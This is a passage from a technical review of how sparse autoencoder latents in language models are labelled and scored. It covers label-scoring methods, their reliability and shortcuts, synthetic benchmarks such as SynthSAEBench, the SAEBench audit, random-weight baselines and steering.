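They do the reverse for a new passage that doesn't activate the latent. If the latent responds to one kind of text, both differences should be positive. But the test was only slightly better than guessing, except for the strongest activations. The small model represents each passage as a whole and gives little weight to the word that activates the latent, so a passage about a tight end may look much like any other football report.

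The next table shows how closely each automatic score followed the authors' own accuracy at finding intruders.

| Score | Correlation with human intruder detection |
|---|---|
| Intruder detection by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.84 |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Detection | 0.50 |
| Example embedding | 0.48 |

Intruder detection has an advantage here because the people and the model did the same task. The sample was small, the raters had designed the test, and two raters who compared results on 40 latents saw only three to five sets of passages for each. Even so, a correlation of 0.84 is high, and Claude tended to find latents less interpretable than the people did, which makes it less likely that the model relied on patterns people can't see.

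Leaving out the label makes the score a better measure of the latent, but people still need labels to use the dictionary.

### Texts that should activate the latent but don't

A latent can get a high score from any of these methods and still miss much of what its label describes. Suppose one passage in 10,000 mentions a tight end, and the latent fires on half of those passages. Then one passage in 20,000 fits the label without activating the latent. A test with 100 random non-activating passages has a 0.5% chance of including such a passage, so the label could easily get a perfect detection score.

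Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, look for such failures by having GPT-4.1-mini write new text. They give it 15 short passages that activate a latent, but no label for it, and ask for ten similar passages. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. Adding automatic labels to the prompt made the new passages activate the latents less often, apparently because some labels were too general.

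Tian and colleagues tested an SAE with about a million latents on Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 latents with a label score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Those 82 are only 6% of the high-scoring latents, although Tian and colleagues say that many interpretable latents have poor sensitivity. However, a user can't tell from the label score which latents belong to the 6%.

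The new passages might have been poor imitations. To check, Tian and colleagues showed people real activating passages alongside one further passage, without saying where it came from. People rated 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the real ones, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. The failures therefore seem to be due to the latents rather than the quality of the passages.

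Feature absorption is one reason a latent can fail to activate on text that matches its label. For example, a "starts with S" latent may not activate on "short". Random passages will seldom reveal these failures, which may be why Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs got similar label scores despite very different rates of absorption.

Tian and colleagues also report that average sensitivity falls as dictionaries get wider, in seven kinds of SAE. The results for different widths are not fully comparable, because the researchers excluded rare latents and those that no longer fired when a passage was shortened. These exclusions removed 51% of latents from SAEs with 65,000 and 79% from those with a million. If the excluded latents are less sensitive than the rest, the true decline is steeper than reported.

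### Weak activations

Latents often fire weakly on text that has little to do with their label, as the Arabic-script latent did. A label written from the strongest examples can miss this, and a score based on the same kind of examples will miss it too.

Paulo and colleagues describe a latent whose strongest examples nearly all contain the word "buffer". From these, Llama wrote a label about things that separate or protect. From the full range of examples, which also included "buff", "buffet" and the television character Buffy, it wrote a label that covered some of these other words too. The second label was more accurate, scoring 0.93 in detection compared with 0.74 for the first, but it also suggests that the latent responds partly to spelling.

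Showing the full range doesn't always help. For another latent, the strongest examples gave a label about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89 in detection. The full range gave a vague label about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54, barely better than guessing.

Paulo and Belrose used intruder detection to test whether weak and strong activations mean the same thing. Llama had to pick the intruder from five passages that all activated the latent, four at a similar strength and one at a different strength. If activation only meant that a concept was present, Llama could only guess. It found a weak intruder among four strong examples 51% of the time, well above the 20% expected from guessing, but found a strong intruder among weak examples only about 13% of the time. The weak examples probably have so little in common that a strong one doesn't stand out.

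### Effects on the model's output

A label that describes when a latent activates may not describe how it affects the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. The text that activates it has no simple pattern, and its detection score is only 0.6.

For such latents they propose intervention scoring. They change the latent's value while the model writes, then show the resulting text to a second model and measure how likely it finds the label:

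S = average of [ log P(label | text with the change) − log P(label | text without it) ]

If turning up the tight-end latent makes the model write about tight ends, the label becomes more likely and S is positive. A strong enough change would make the model repeat the same few words, which are easy to label, so researchers should compare only changes of equal strength. Paulo and colleagues measure strength as the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the change.

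Latents with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average. Discarding every latent with a poor label score would therefore remove some that clearly affect the output.

Labels can also score well and still be wrong. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL by checking when the neurons fired and by intervening on them. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates and "little to no causal efficacy". Neurons are harder to label than latents, but the scoring method was the same.

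### Scores that don't require reading the label

A high score is evidence for a label only if the scoring model could not have scored as well without the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, October 2026, preprint) shows that simple rules can outscore language models on some public test data without using the label.

The main example comes from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE latents with their labels and scores. Chen took 500 random latents from an SAE on GPT-2 small and their 1,001 stored fuzzing tests. Each test has 20 passages that activate the latent and five that don't. The activating passages are 17 tokens long, cut so that the strongest activation usually falls on the ninth token, so that token is nearly always marked. In the non-activating passages, the marks fall elsewhere.

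For the tight-end latent, the word "end" would usually be marked and in the middle of the passage. A rule that answers yes whenever the middle token is marked has a balanced accuracy of 0.979 across the 500 latents. The language models that did the original scoring, which were given the labels, reached 0.838. A second rule, which uses only the number of marks, reaches 0.969 because the non-activating passages have more of them (3.6 on average, compared with 1.9).

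The 0.979 figure depends on marks that Chen reconstructed from the website's code, because Neuronpedia didn't store which tokens were marked. Chen also had to infer which version of the code Neuronpedia had used. If the marks in non-activating passages fell at random positions instead, the middle-token rule would score 0.880. That is still above 0.838 on average, but the rule would score higher on only 523 of the 1,001 tests. The result for the number of marks is more reliable because it doesn't depend on where they fall.

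The language models also showed no sign of using the middle-token cue. Chen looked at the few passages where the cue gives the wrong answer, 16 for each of three models. Each model accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 activating passages with an unmarked middle token, and rejected all five non-activating passages with a marked one. Sixteen passages are too few to rule out some reliance on the cue. The models did better on latents where counting marks works well, which could mean that they used the count or that those latents are easier to judge.

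Other test sets have different cues. EleutherAI's current software always marks the same position in non-activating passages, and a rule based on that position scores 0.978. SAEBench uses detection with unmarked passages, so these rules don't apply to it.

Simulation has a related weakness, because its score combines all the passages into one correlation. Suppose we add a second eight-word passage to the Gronkowski sentence, and the tight-end latent never fires on it. A model that predicts 1 for every word of the first passage and 0 for every word of the second gets a correlation of 0.37 without distinguishing between words within either passage. In OpenAI's data for GPT-2 XL, the five most strongly activating passages come first. Predicting activity only on those five scores 0.227 on average, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 wasn't given the order, so it could not have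 used this shortcut, but the comparison shows that a score of 0.160 requires little skill at predicting activity on individual tokens.

Chen proposes several controls:

- Report every score next to the best score that a rule can get on the same data without the label.
- Repeat the test with the labels shuffled between latents. The score should collapse.
- Cut passages at random positions, so that the strongest activation can fall anywhere.
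- Give each non-activating passage a set of marks copied from an activating one. Any rule based on marks alone then has an expected balanced accuracy of 0.5.
- For simulation, report separately how well the model predicts differences within each passage.

Chen has not yet built a test with copied marks, but did try random cutting with 49 latents. With random cutting, the best rule based on position scored only 0.015 in simulation. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, scored 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 with the right labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones. Language models can therefore use the labels when the position cue is removed.

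The cues have not been shown to change which latents look best. Jev's scores on Neuronpedia's passages and on the randomly cut ones ranked the latents similarly, with a correlation of 0.73. Its average score was 0.331 on the randomly cut passages and 0.478 on Neuronpedia's, which were also shorter and included a different mix of examples. The size of a score is therefore hard to interpret on its own, and comparing scores from different pipelines is even riskier.

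### What people still decide

Language models do the reading, but people design the test, and their choices can affect a score more than the SAE does. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 latents in each experiment while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability as

ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within latents)

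The variance within latents is how much the same latent's score varies when the procedure changes. An ICC near 1 means latents keep their scores, and one near 0 means the differences between latents' scores are mostly noise. The two values in each cell below are for SAEs on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| the random choice of passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
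| the collection of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| the model that writes the label | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| the wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Simulation and detection scores depend much less on a label's wording than on which passages are in the test. The ten latents that scored highest on one random choice of passages were hardly more likely than chance to be in the top ten on another. Fuzzing was unreliable throughout, although it agreed best with human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' experiment. Both results could be right, since ICC is also low when most latents have similar scores. The human comparison also covered only 81 labels.

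Averages over many latents are steadier. Mean detection scores on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. But the differences between SAE designs were also small and depended on which score was used. Matryoshka and standard SAEs differed by 0.44 standard deviations in simulation and by almost nothing in fuzzing. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the test with several random samples of passages before claiming one design is better.

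Some choices affect what counts as a concept. Paulo and colleagues instruct the model to keep its label short and not to list alternatives, so a latent with two clear meanings will tend to get a poor label. Their 32-token passages can't show a pattern that spans several pages. Their human-written examples also apply the tight-end label inconsistently, though either answer is defensible. In the detection prompt, a sentence about a "defensive end" doesn't fit the label, while in the fuzzing prompt, marks on "running backs" and on the "end" of "Defensive end" do.

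People also set the thresholds. Tian and colleagues count a latent as interpretable if its label score is at least 0.9, and Neuronpedia's code marks a token if its activation is at least 30% of the passage's maximum. *CE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that scores latents without labels, subtracts a penalty based on sparsity. Its designers chose the penalty's size to match the results of existing methods as closely as possible, so any bias in the older scores can pass into the new one.

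### Choosing dictionaries by label score

Researchers already use label scores to argue for one SAE design over another. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) supports its method by showing that detection scores stay almost the same when L0 rises from 32 to 128, whereas they tend to fall for TopK and BatchTopK. Researchers could easily go further and train many SAEs, then keep the one with the highest score. Scoring 1,000 latents in each of 32 SAEs by detection with Llama would cost less than $200.

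Training on a label score is much harder. The score has no usable gradient, and every update to the SAE could make the existing labels out of date. Bills and colleagues experimented with "direction finding", a search for directions in a layer that are easier to explain than its neurons. For an SAE, one could train a small model to imitate the scorer and use its gradients instead. Chen's results suggest a problem with this. A small model trained on Neuronpedia's passages and labels predicted where new latents fire with a correlation of 0.526, but the same model trained without labels reached 0.438. An SAE trained to score well with such a model would get most of its reward whether or not the labels fitted.

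A deeper problem for both selection and training is that latents can be easy to describe without explaining much. A dictionary could have one latent for each token in GPT-2's vocabulary, which fires whenever that token is the current one. Every latent would have an obvious label, such as "the word end". The labels would score almost perfectly on detection and fuzzing, the latents would have almost perfect sensitivity, and L0 would be 1. Yet the dictionary would show only which token the model had just read. It would fail a fidelity test in most layers, because activations also contain information about context. But among SAEs with similar fidelity, choosing the one with the highest label score would still favour latents for single words over a latent for something like sarcasm, which is harder to describe and to recognise in a short passage.

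Selecting for high label scores also favours narrow latents. Paulo and colleagues found that wider SAEs get higher label scores, while Tian and colleagues found that the latents of wider SAEs are less sensitive. Choosing the width by label score would therefore tend to lead to a larger dictionary, with latents that are individually easier to name but more likely to miss cases that their names cover. For example, a latent labelled "deceptive statements" could contribute to the larger dictionary's higher score even if it failed to activate on half of the lies.

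## Testing the scores with known features and random baselines

Since nobody knows a language model's true features, researchers have to test the scores in cases where they know part of the answer. They can build synthetic activations from features they chose and check whether better dictionaries score higher. They can also score something that should do badly, such as an SAE with random weights.

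### Building activations from known features

Most of the synthetic tests in earlier sections used fewer than a hundred features. SynthSAEBench, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released in February 2026, has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. It generates each activation in five steps:

1. Draw a random number for each feature from a normal distribution. The numbers are weakly correlated, typically by about 0.05 in either direction.
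2. Switch a feature on if its number is above a threshold, which determines how often the feature fires. For a rate of 2.5%, the threshold is 1.96.
3. Switch off any feature whose parent is off. This applies to 10,880 features, which form 128 trees with four children at each branch. Only one of the four can be on at a time, just as one animal can't be both a dog and a bird.
4. Give each remaining feature a strength, usually around 4 or 5, and scale a child's strength by its parent's.
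5. Multiply each feature's direction by its strength, and add up the results and a fixed offset.

The target firing rates range from 40% for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest, and an average of 34 features are active at once. Each feature's direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with the closest other feature's direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

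They recommend training SAEs with only 4,096 latents on this data, because a real SAE probably also has fewer latents than the network has features. Two measures compare the SAE with the true features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different true feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then averages the absolute cosine similarity between the paired directions. The F1 score treats each latent as a detector for the true feature whose direction is most similar to its own.

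The MCC and the F1 score can disagree. Suppose a latent points exactly along the "dog" direction and fires on every dog input, but also on an equal number of other inputs. It contributes the maximum of 1 to the MCC, but its precision is only 0.5, so its F1 score is 0.67.

### Which designs find the features

Matryoshka SAEs find the features best, with the highest MCC and F1, despite their poor reconstruction. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs are close to each other and somewhat worse at finding features, and standard ReLU SAEs do poorly on every measure. This order mostly held when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the correlations, firing rates or tree depth. However, ReLU SAEs had the best MCC when the strength of each feature varied widely.

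The best design reached an F1 score of only about 0.88. Raising L0 reduced missed cases but added false positives, as it did for first-letter latents. The SAEs fell short even though the synthetic activations are sparse sums of directions, so the failures of SAEs on language models can't all be due to networks representing concepts in some other way.

Matching Pursuit SAEs gave the best reconstructions, but their latents matched the true features poorly. These SAEs build a code one latent at a time by choosing the latent whose direction best matches the activation, subtracting its contribution, and repeating with what is left. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the features into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, Matching Pursuit explained more of the variance but found the features less well. With more overlap, more of the wrong latents can slightly reduce the error,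 and a careful search can select them. This supports Bricken and colleagues' decision to keep their encoder simple. O'Neill and colleagues had found that an iterative search recovered true codes better than an ordinary encoder, but such a search may help when the dictionary is already good even if it is a bad way to learn the dictionary.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) found a larger gap between reconstruction quality and feature recovery in its own synthetic data. The data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and the SAEs had the correct width and L0. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only 3, counting those matched with a cosine similarity above 0.8, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka also recovered almost none, yet all three explained about 67% of the variance.

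In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. Every feature counts equally in these percentages, so they may make the SAEs look worse than they are in practice. With these firing rates, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, and the most common 43% account for about 99%.

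The test is also harder than SynthSAEBench. The overlap between its features is about 0.36, compared with 0.15 in SynthSAEBench by the same measure, and may be far more than in a language model. This greater overlap could explain why Matryoshka SAEs do so much worse here. Still, four SAEs with the same explained variance recovered very different numbers of features, so explained variance alone cannot show that an SAE has found the features.

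### The tests in SAEBench

Synthetic data leaves out anything about real networks that its designers did not think of, and nobody knows how strong its correlations or how deep its trees should be. Researchers therefore also compare SAEs on real models, usually with SAEBench. Chanin, who helped write both benchmarks, audited six of its tests in May 2026:

| Test | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Choose the few latents that best predict a property, such as a text's language, and measure how accurate a classifier is when it sees only those latents. The test uses five datasets. |
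| sae-probes | Do the same with 113 datasets and a more careful way of fitting the classifier. |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Train a classifier to recognise professions from data in which, for example, every doctor is a man. Remove the latents most related to gender and measure how far this corrects the classifier. |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Train a classifier for each of several professions. Remove the latents that matter most to one classifier, and compare the damage to it with the damage to the others. |
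| Label score | Label some latents automatically and score the labels by detection, as in the previous section. |
| RAVEL | Change one fact that the model gives about an entity, such as a city's country, without changing others, such as its language. |

### Noise and training

Chanin first ran each test five times on the same SAE, a public one for Gemma-2-2B with 65,000 latents. Only the random seed changed, so any difference between runs is noise in the test. The last column gives the smallest difference between two SAEs, each tested once, that would be significant at the 95% level. This is about 3.93 times the standard deviation across the five runs.

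| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Label score, 1,000 latents | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

The smallest reliable difference in TPP is larger than the TPP score itself. Label scores are fairly steady here because the test averages over 1,000 latents, which fits van der Ben and colleagues' results.

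Chanin next trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens and tested them at 28 points throughout training. Most scores rose over time. For all four SAEs, TPP rose when the test removed ten or fewer latents but fell when it removed 50 or more. SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even when the test removed the usual ten latents, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

Chanin takes a score that falls during training as a sign that the metric is bad. This assumes that training improves the features, which is not certain. An SAE could, for instance, develop more absorption as it gets better at its training objective, and the score from a good metric would then fall. Synthetic data can show whether the metric is bad or the features got worse, because the quality of the features is known.

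### Comparing the scores with the truth

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, using five designs at seven values of L0, and built synthetic versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR. A probing task might be to determine whether feature 1,347 is on, or whether features 17 and 1,098 are both on. Label scores and RAVEL have no synthetic version because they need real text and a real model.

The table shows how closely each test's ranking of the 35 SAEs agrees with their ranking by MCC. A rank correlation of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and −1 means that they are reversed. Probing used 1, 4 and 16 latents, while TPP and SCR removed 10, 100 and 500 latents.

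| Test | Fewest latents | Middle setting | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing scores reflect reasonably well how closely an SAE's latents match the known features. As a control, Chanin also used rare features that SAEs of this width are not expected to learn. On these, the correlations between sparse probing and MCC were weak or negative, as they should be. TPP had higher correlations on the control features than on the features the SAEs should learn, which suggests that it measures something other than the quality of the latents.

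Sparse probing has weaknesses too. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE detected single features with more than 99% accuracy, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so the test can't separate good SAEs from very good ones. It also tracks F1 less well, with correlations between −0.22 and 0.52. The classifier can learn to ignore weak activations, so it doesn't penalise a latent for firing too often.

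SCR's most striking failure was ranking a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs at the usual setting. Chanin built the dictionary from the directions of the first 4,096 features and gave it their exact activations, so its MCC and F1 are both 1. One possible reason for the low ranking is that the test always removes ten latents at this setting. If a perfect dictionary represents the unwanted feature with a single latent, removing nine more can only do harm, whereas removing ten latents helps an SAE that spreads the feature over all ten. This would also help explain why SCR gets worse as the test removes more latents.

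Chanin advises against using either SCR or TPP. The case against SCR is less clear at its usual setting than at higher ones, since its correlation with MCC at the usual setting is 0.65. But that correlation ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 across variants of the synthetic data, each with only five trained SAEs. Earlier findings about spurious correlations, including the one that counted against Karvonen's fine-tuning method, therefore need support from other tests.

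### Separating similar SAEs

A useful metric also has to detect small differences between designs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, which differed only in how many smaller dictionaries the loss included at each training step. Each variant had three training runs with different seeds, and each run had several checkpoints. For each metric, Chanin calculated

share = variance between variants / (variance between variants + variance between seeds + variance between checkpoints)

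In simulations with pure noise, the share exceeded 0.20 less than once in 1,000 trials. Only 7 of the 34 metrics passed this mark:

| Metric | Share |
|---|---|
| Proportion of latents in use | 0.78 |
| Cosine similarity of reconstruction and activation | 0.40 |
| Fraction of variance explained | 0.39 |
| Mean squared error | 0.39 |
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.27 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.25 |
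| RAVEL | 0.25 |

There are effectively fewer than seven useful metrics, because explained variance and squared error contain almost the same information. Label scores had a share of 0.16, and SCR and TPP at their usual settings had about 0.1. The metrics also disagreed about which variant was best. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for the four very different SAEs in the training experiment.

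Squared error separated those four SAEs best as well. The differences in squared error between them were 14 times as large as the random variation between checkpoints, compared with about 6 times for sae-probes and 1.8 times for label scores. This is probably because squared error is an average over a huge number of values and doesn't depend on a small sample of latents, a fitted classifier or a language model judge. Training also minimises it directly, so runs with different seeds end up with nearly the same error.

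Squared error's repeatability doesn't make it the right target. As Chanin points out, an arbitrary function of the latents could be just as repeatable. In all three training runs, the variant with the fewest smaller dictionaries scored best on squared error, while the variant with the second fewest scored best on sae-probes with five latents. More generally, Matching Pursuit SAEs score better than Matryoshka SAEs on squared error, although Matryoshka SAEs are better at finding the known features. A researcher who chose designs by squared error because it gives the clearest signal would steadily move towards worse features.

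The audit also has limits. The experiments on training and on similar SAEs used only one layer of one language model. Three seeds are the minimum for separating the sources of variance, and the Matryoshka variants trained on only 300 million tokens, so they may have improved with more training. Chanin also uses a lenient standard, counting a metric as valid if it tracks either MCC or F1. TPP with 500 latents removed would pass because its correlation with MCC is 0.60, even though its correlation with F1 is −0.49. A metric that passes every check could still be inaccurate for language models.

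### Damaged SAEs

A score should at least distinguish a broken SAE from a working one. Chanin made two broken versions of a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B. One had a shuffled decoder, so each latent fired as before but contributed another latent's direction. The other had random weights and a threshold chosen to match the original's L0.

| Test | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
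| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Label score | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Label scores and both kinds of probing did not detect the shuffled decoder at all, because they depend only on when latents fire. Someone who relied on them could recommend an SAE whose latents all have the wrong directions. SCR and TPP did detect it, so a metric that ranks working SAEs poorly can still be good at detecting a broken one.

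The random SAE scored lower on all six tests. But its score of about 0.74 on the probing tests would look respectable to someone who didn't know that random weights can reach it.

### Labels for an untrained network

Instead of damaging the SAE, researchers can randomise the network that it is supposed to explain. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model they compared five versions:

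- the trained model
- the model as it was before training
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights
- the same, but keeping the trained vectors that represent each token
- a control that keeps the trained weights but replaces the input with noise, so that a word gets a new random vector every time it appears

Heap and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B to label 100 latents from each SAE, then scored the labels mainly by fuzzing. They report the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a correctly marked example gets a higher rating than an incorrectly marked one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

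In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The trained and randomised versions were also much closer to each other in explained variance than either was to the control. Training some of the SAEs on ten times as much text did not change this pattern.

An SAE can learn easily labelled latents from an untrained network because the network's random weights turn every occurrence of a word into a similar activation. One such latent fires on "papers", whether the text is about abrasive papers, student essays or a vehicle's documents. The label is accurate, but the latent doesn't reflect anything the network has learned. The control has no latents like this because the same word never produces the same input twice.

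Heap and colleagues found a difference between the trained and randomised networks by measuring the entropy of each latent's activity across tokens, which is low if the latent fires on only one token. This entropy rose in later layers of the trained model but stayed low in the randomised models. In the randomised models, latents that fired on many tokens tended to have poor label scores. Some latents in the trained model fired on many tokens and were still easy to label, such as one in layer 20 that fires on parts of surnames, including Dunham and Jolie.

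Heap and colleagues say that the result does not show that SAEs fail on trained models. The label scores are also arguably correct, since a latent for "papers" is easy to describe. But a high average score is not evidence that the SAE has found something the network learned. Even an SAE with only twice as many latents as dimensions and an L0 of 4 had label scores similar to the usual SAEs, though its reconstructions were much worse.

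Earlier experiments had found clearer differences between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues' label scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one, and a 2024 study by Karvonen and others found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for the randomised versions of their smallest models. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in the data. Single words, by contrast, are rare and meaningful even before a network processes them.

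### Partly random SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and made part of the SAE random. They trained three kinds of baseline:

- With a frozen decoder, every latent keeps a random direction, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, directions can change but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.
- With a frozen encoder, random weights determine what each latent responds to, and training adjusts only its threshold and its decoder direction.

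They compared these baselines with fully trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3 8B. The main SAEs had 73,728 latents and trained on 500 million tokens. These are the headline results:

| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Label score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| RAVEL | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match the trained SAEs, so good scores on the usual metrics do not show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They suspect that ordinary SAEs also learn "lazily", removing most of the error through small adjustments to random directions. If so, lazy learning could help explain why SAEs with different random seeds share so few latents.

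"Match" is a little too strong, because the gap of 0.03 in label scores is about twice the smallest reliable difference in Chanin's audit, although the audit used a different SAE. The baselines are also less random than they sound, because a soft-frozen latent can learn a great deal. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any feature, while two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

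The frozen decoder is also a weak test of label scores and probing because its encoder is fully trained, and Chanin's shuffled decoder shows that those scores don't depend on the decoder. When Chanin randomised both the encoder and the decoder, every score fell, and the RAVEL score fell by more than half. The metrics can therefore detect an SAE that has learned nothing, but they barely distinguish one that learned its directions freely from one that learned under severe restrictions.

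This makes the baselines useful for judging new designs. A label score of 0.90 is much less impressive if an SAE with partly random weights gets 0.87.

### Where description length stands

None of these studies uses description length as a main score. The closest is Anthropic's 2023 experiment on synthetic data, which tested whether a bit count can be used to find the right SAE width, but not whether it ranks SAE designs correctly or distinguishes random SAEs from trained ones.

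Description length should pass some of these tests. It would detect the shuffled decoder, because the reconstructions would no longer be within the allowed error. It should also be lower for the fully trained SAEs than for the partly random ones, which leave more error to encode. If that error resembles Gaussian noise spread evenly over the 2,304 dimensions, explaining 85% of the variance instead of 79% saves about 560 bits per token. For comparison, encoding 160 active latents out of 73,728 takes about 3,700 bits at 7 bits per value.

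Matching Pursuit would be a harder case. At the same width and L0, the simple formula gives every design the same number of bits, so Matching Pursuit would win because it has the lowest error, even though its latents match the true features poorly. Using the entropy of each latent might change the ranking. Chanin's perfect dictionary could also lose to a trained SAE, because it leaves out 12,288 features and the trained SAE might reduce its error by mixing some of them into its latents. Researchers could test this quickly, since training an SAE on SynthSAEBench takes only 15 to 20 minutes on one GPU.

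## Whether features that score better are more useful

Researchers can also test an SAE by using its latents in practical tasks. If the latents match concepts that the model uses, they should help detect a concept in text or make the model write about it. Researchers can measure success at these tasks without asking anyone to rate the latents.

### Label scores and steering

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* compares label scores with steering, which means changing activations to influence what a model writes. To steer with a latent, the researchers add its decoder direction v to the activation:

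x_steered = x + αmv

where m is a typical scale for the latent, such as its largest value, and α sets the strength. A language model then rates the resulting text from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the target concept (C), follows the user's instruction (I) and reads fluently (F). The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

A response rated 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5. A 0 on any of the three ratings makes the score 0, so text that constantly mentions the concept but doesn't follow the instruction scores 0.

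The study covers 90 SAEs, 30 for each of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B. Each has about 16,000 latents, and together they span five designs and L0 values from about 50 to 820. For every pair of SAEs, the researchers checked whether the one with the higher label score also steered better. Kendall's rank correlation, roughly the share of pairs in which it did minus the share in which it didn't, was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. The SAE with the higher label score therefore steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

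Even this may overstate the connection, because the concepts come from the latents' own labels, so a wrong label can lower both scores. The correlation also depended on sparsity. It was 0.54 at an L0 of about 50 but slightly negative at 520 and 820. With 15 SAEs at each level, only the 0.54 is clearly different from zero.

The researchers suspected that many latents have little effect on the output, whatever their labels. They amplified each latent and measured how much this changed

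C_k = −(1/k) Σ ln p(t)

where the sum runs over the k most likely next tokens. A large change in either direction means that the latent strongly affects how confident the model is. They grouped latents by the size of this change and kept the group that steered best for each SAE. The table compares the average steering scores with those for all latents and for latents chosen by their "output score", an earlier measure of a latent's effect on the output.

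| Latents used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| chosen by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| chosen by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Both selection methods help a lot, and neither requires human ratings. The paper reports that the new method improves on the output score by 52.52% on average, but the gains calculated from its table are 41%, 37% and 13%. The larger figure may be an average over individual SAEs. Choosing the best group after seeing how each one steered also somewhat inflates the new method's results.

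The correlation between label scores and the percentage improvement in steering from selection was −0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. The paper concludes that interpretability is even less related to usefulness among the latents that steer best. But percentage improvement doesn't show how well each SAE steers after selection. Suppose selection raises one SAE's steering score from 0.10 to 0.20 and another's from 0.20 to 0.40. Both improve by 100%, so the improvement is unrelated to their label scores, but the second still has twice the steering score. Label scores could therefore still be weakly correlated with steering scores after selection. The label scores are also averages for each whole SAE, so the result doesn't show whether the selected latents are hard to interpret.

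### Classifiers built on latents

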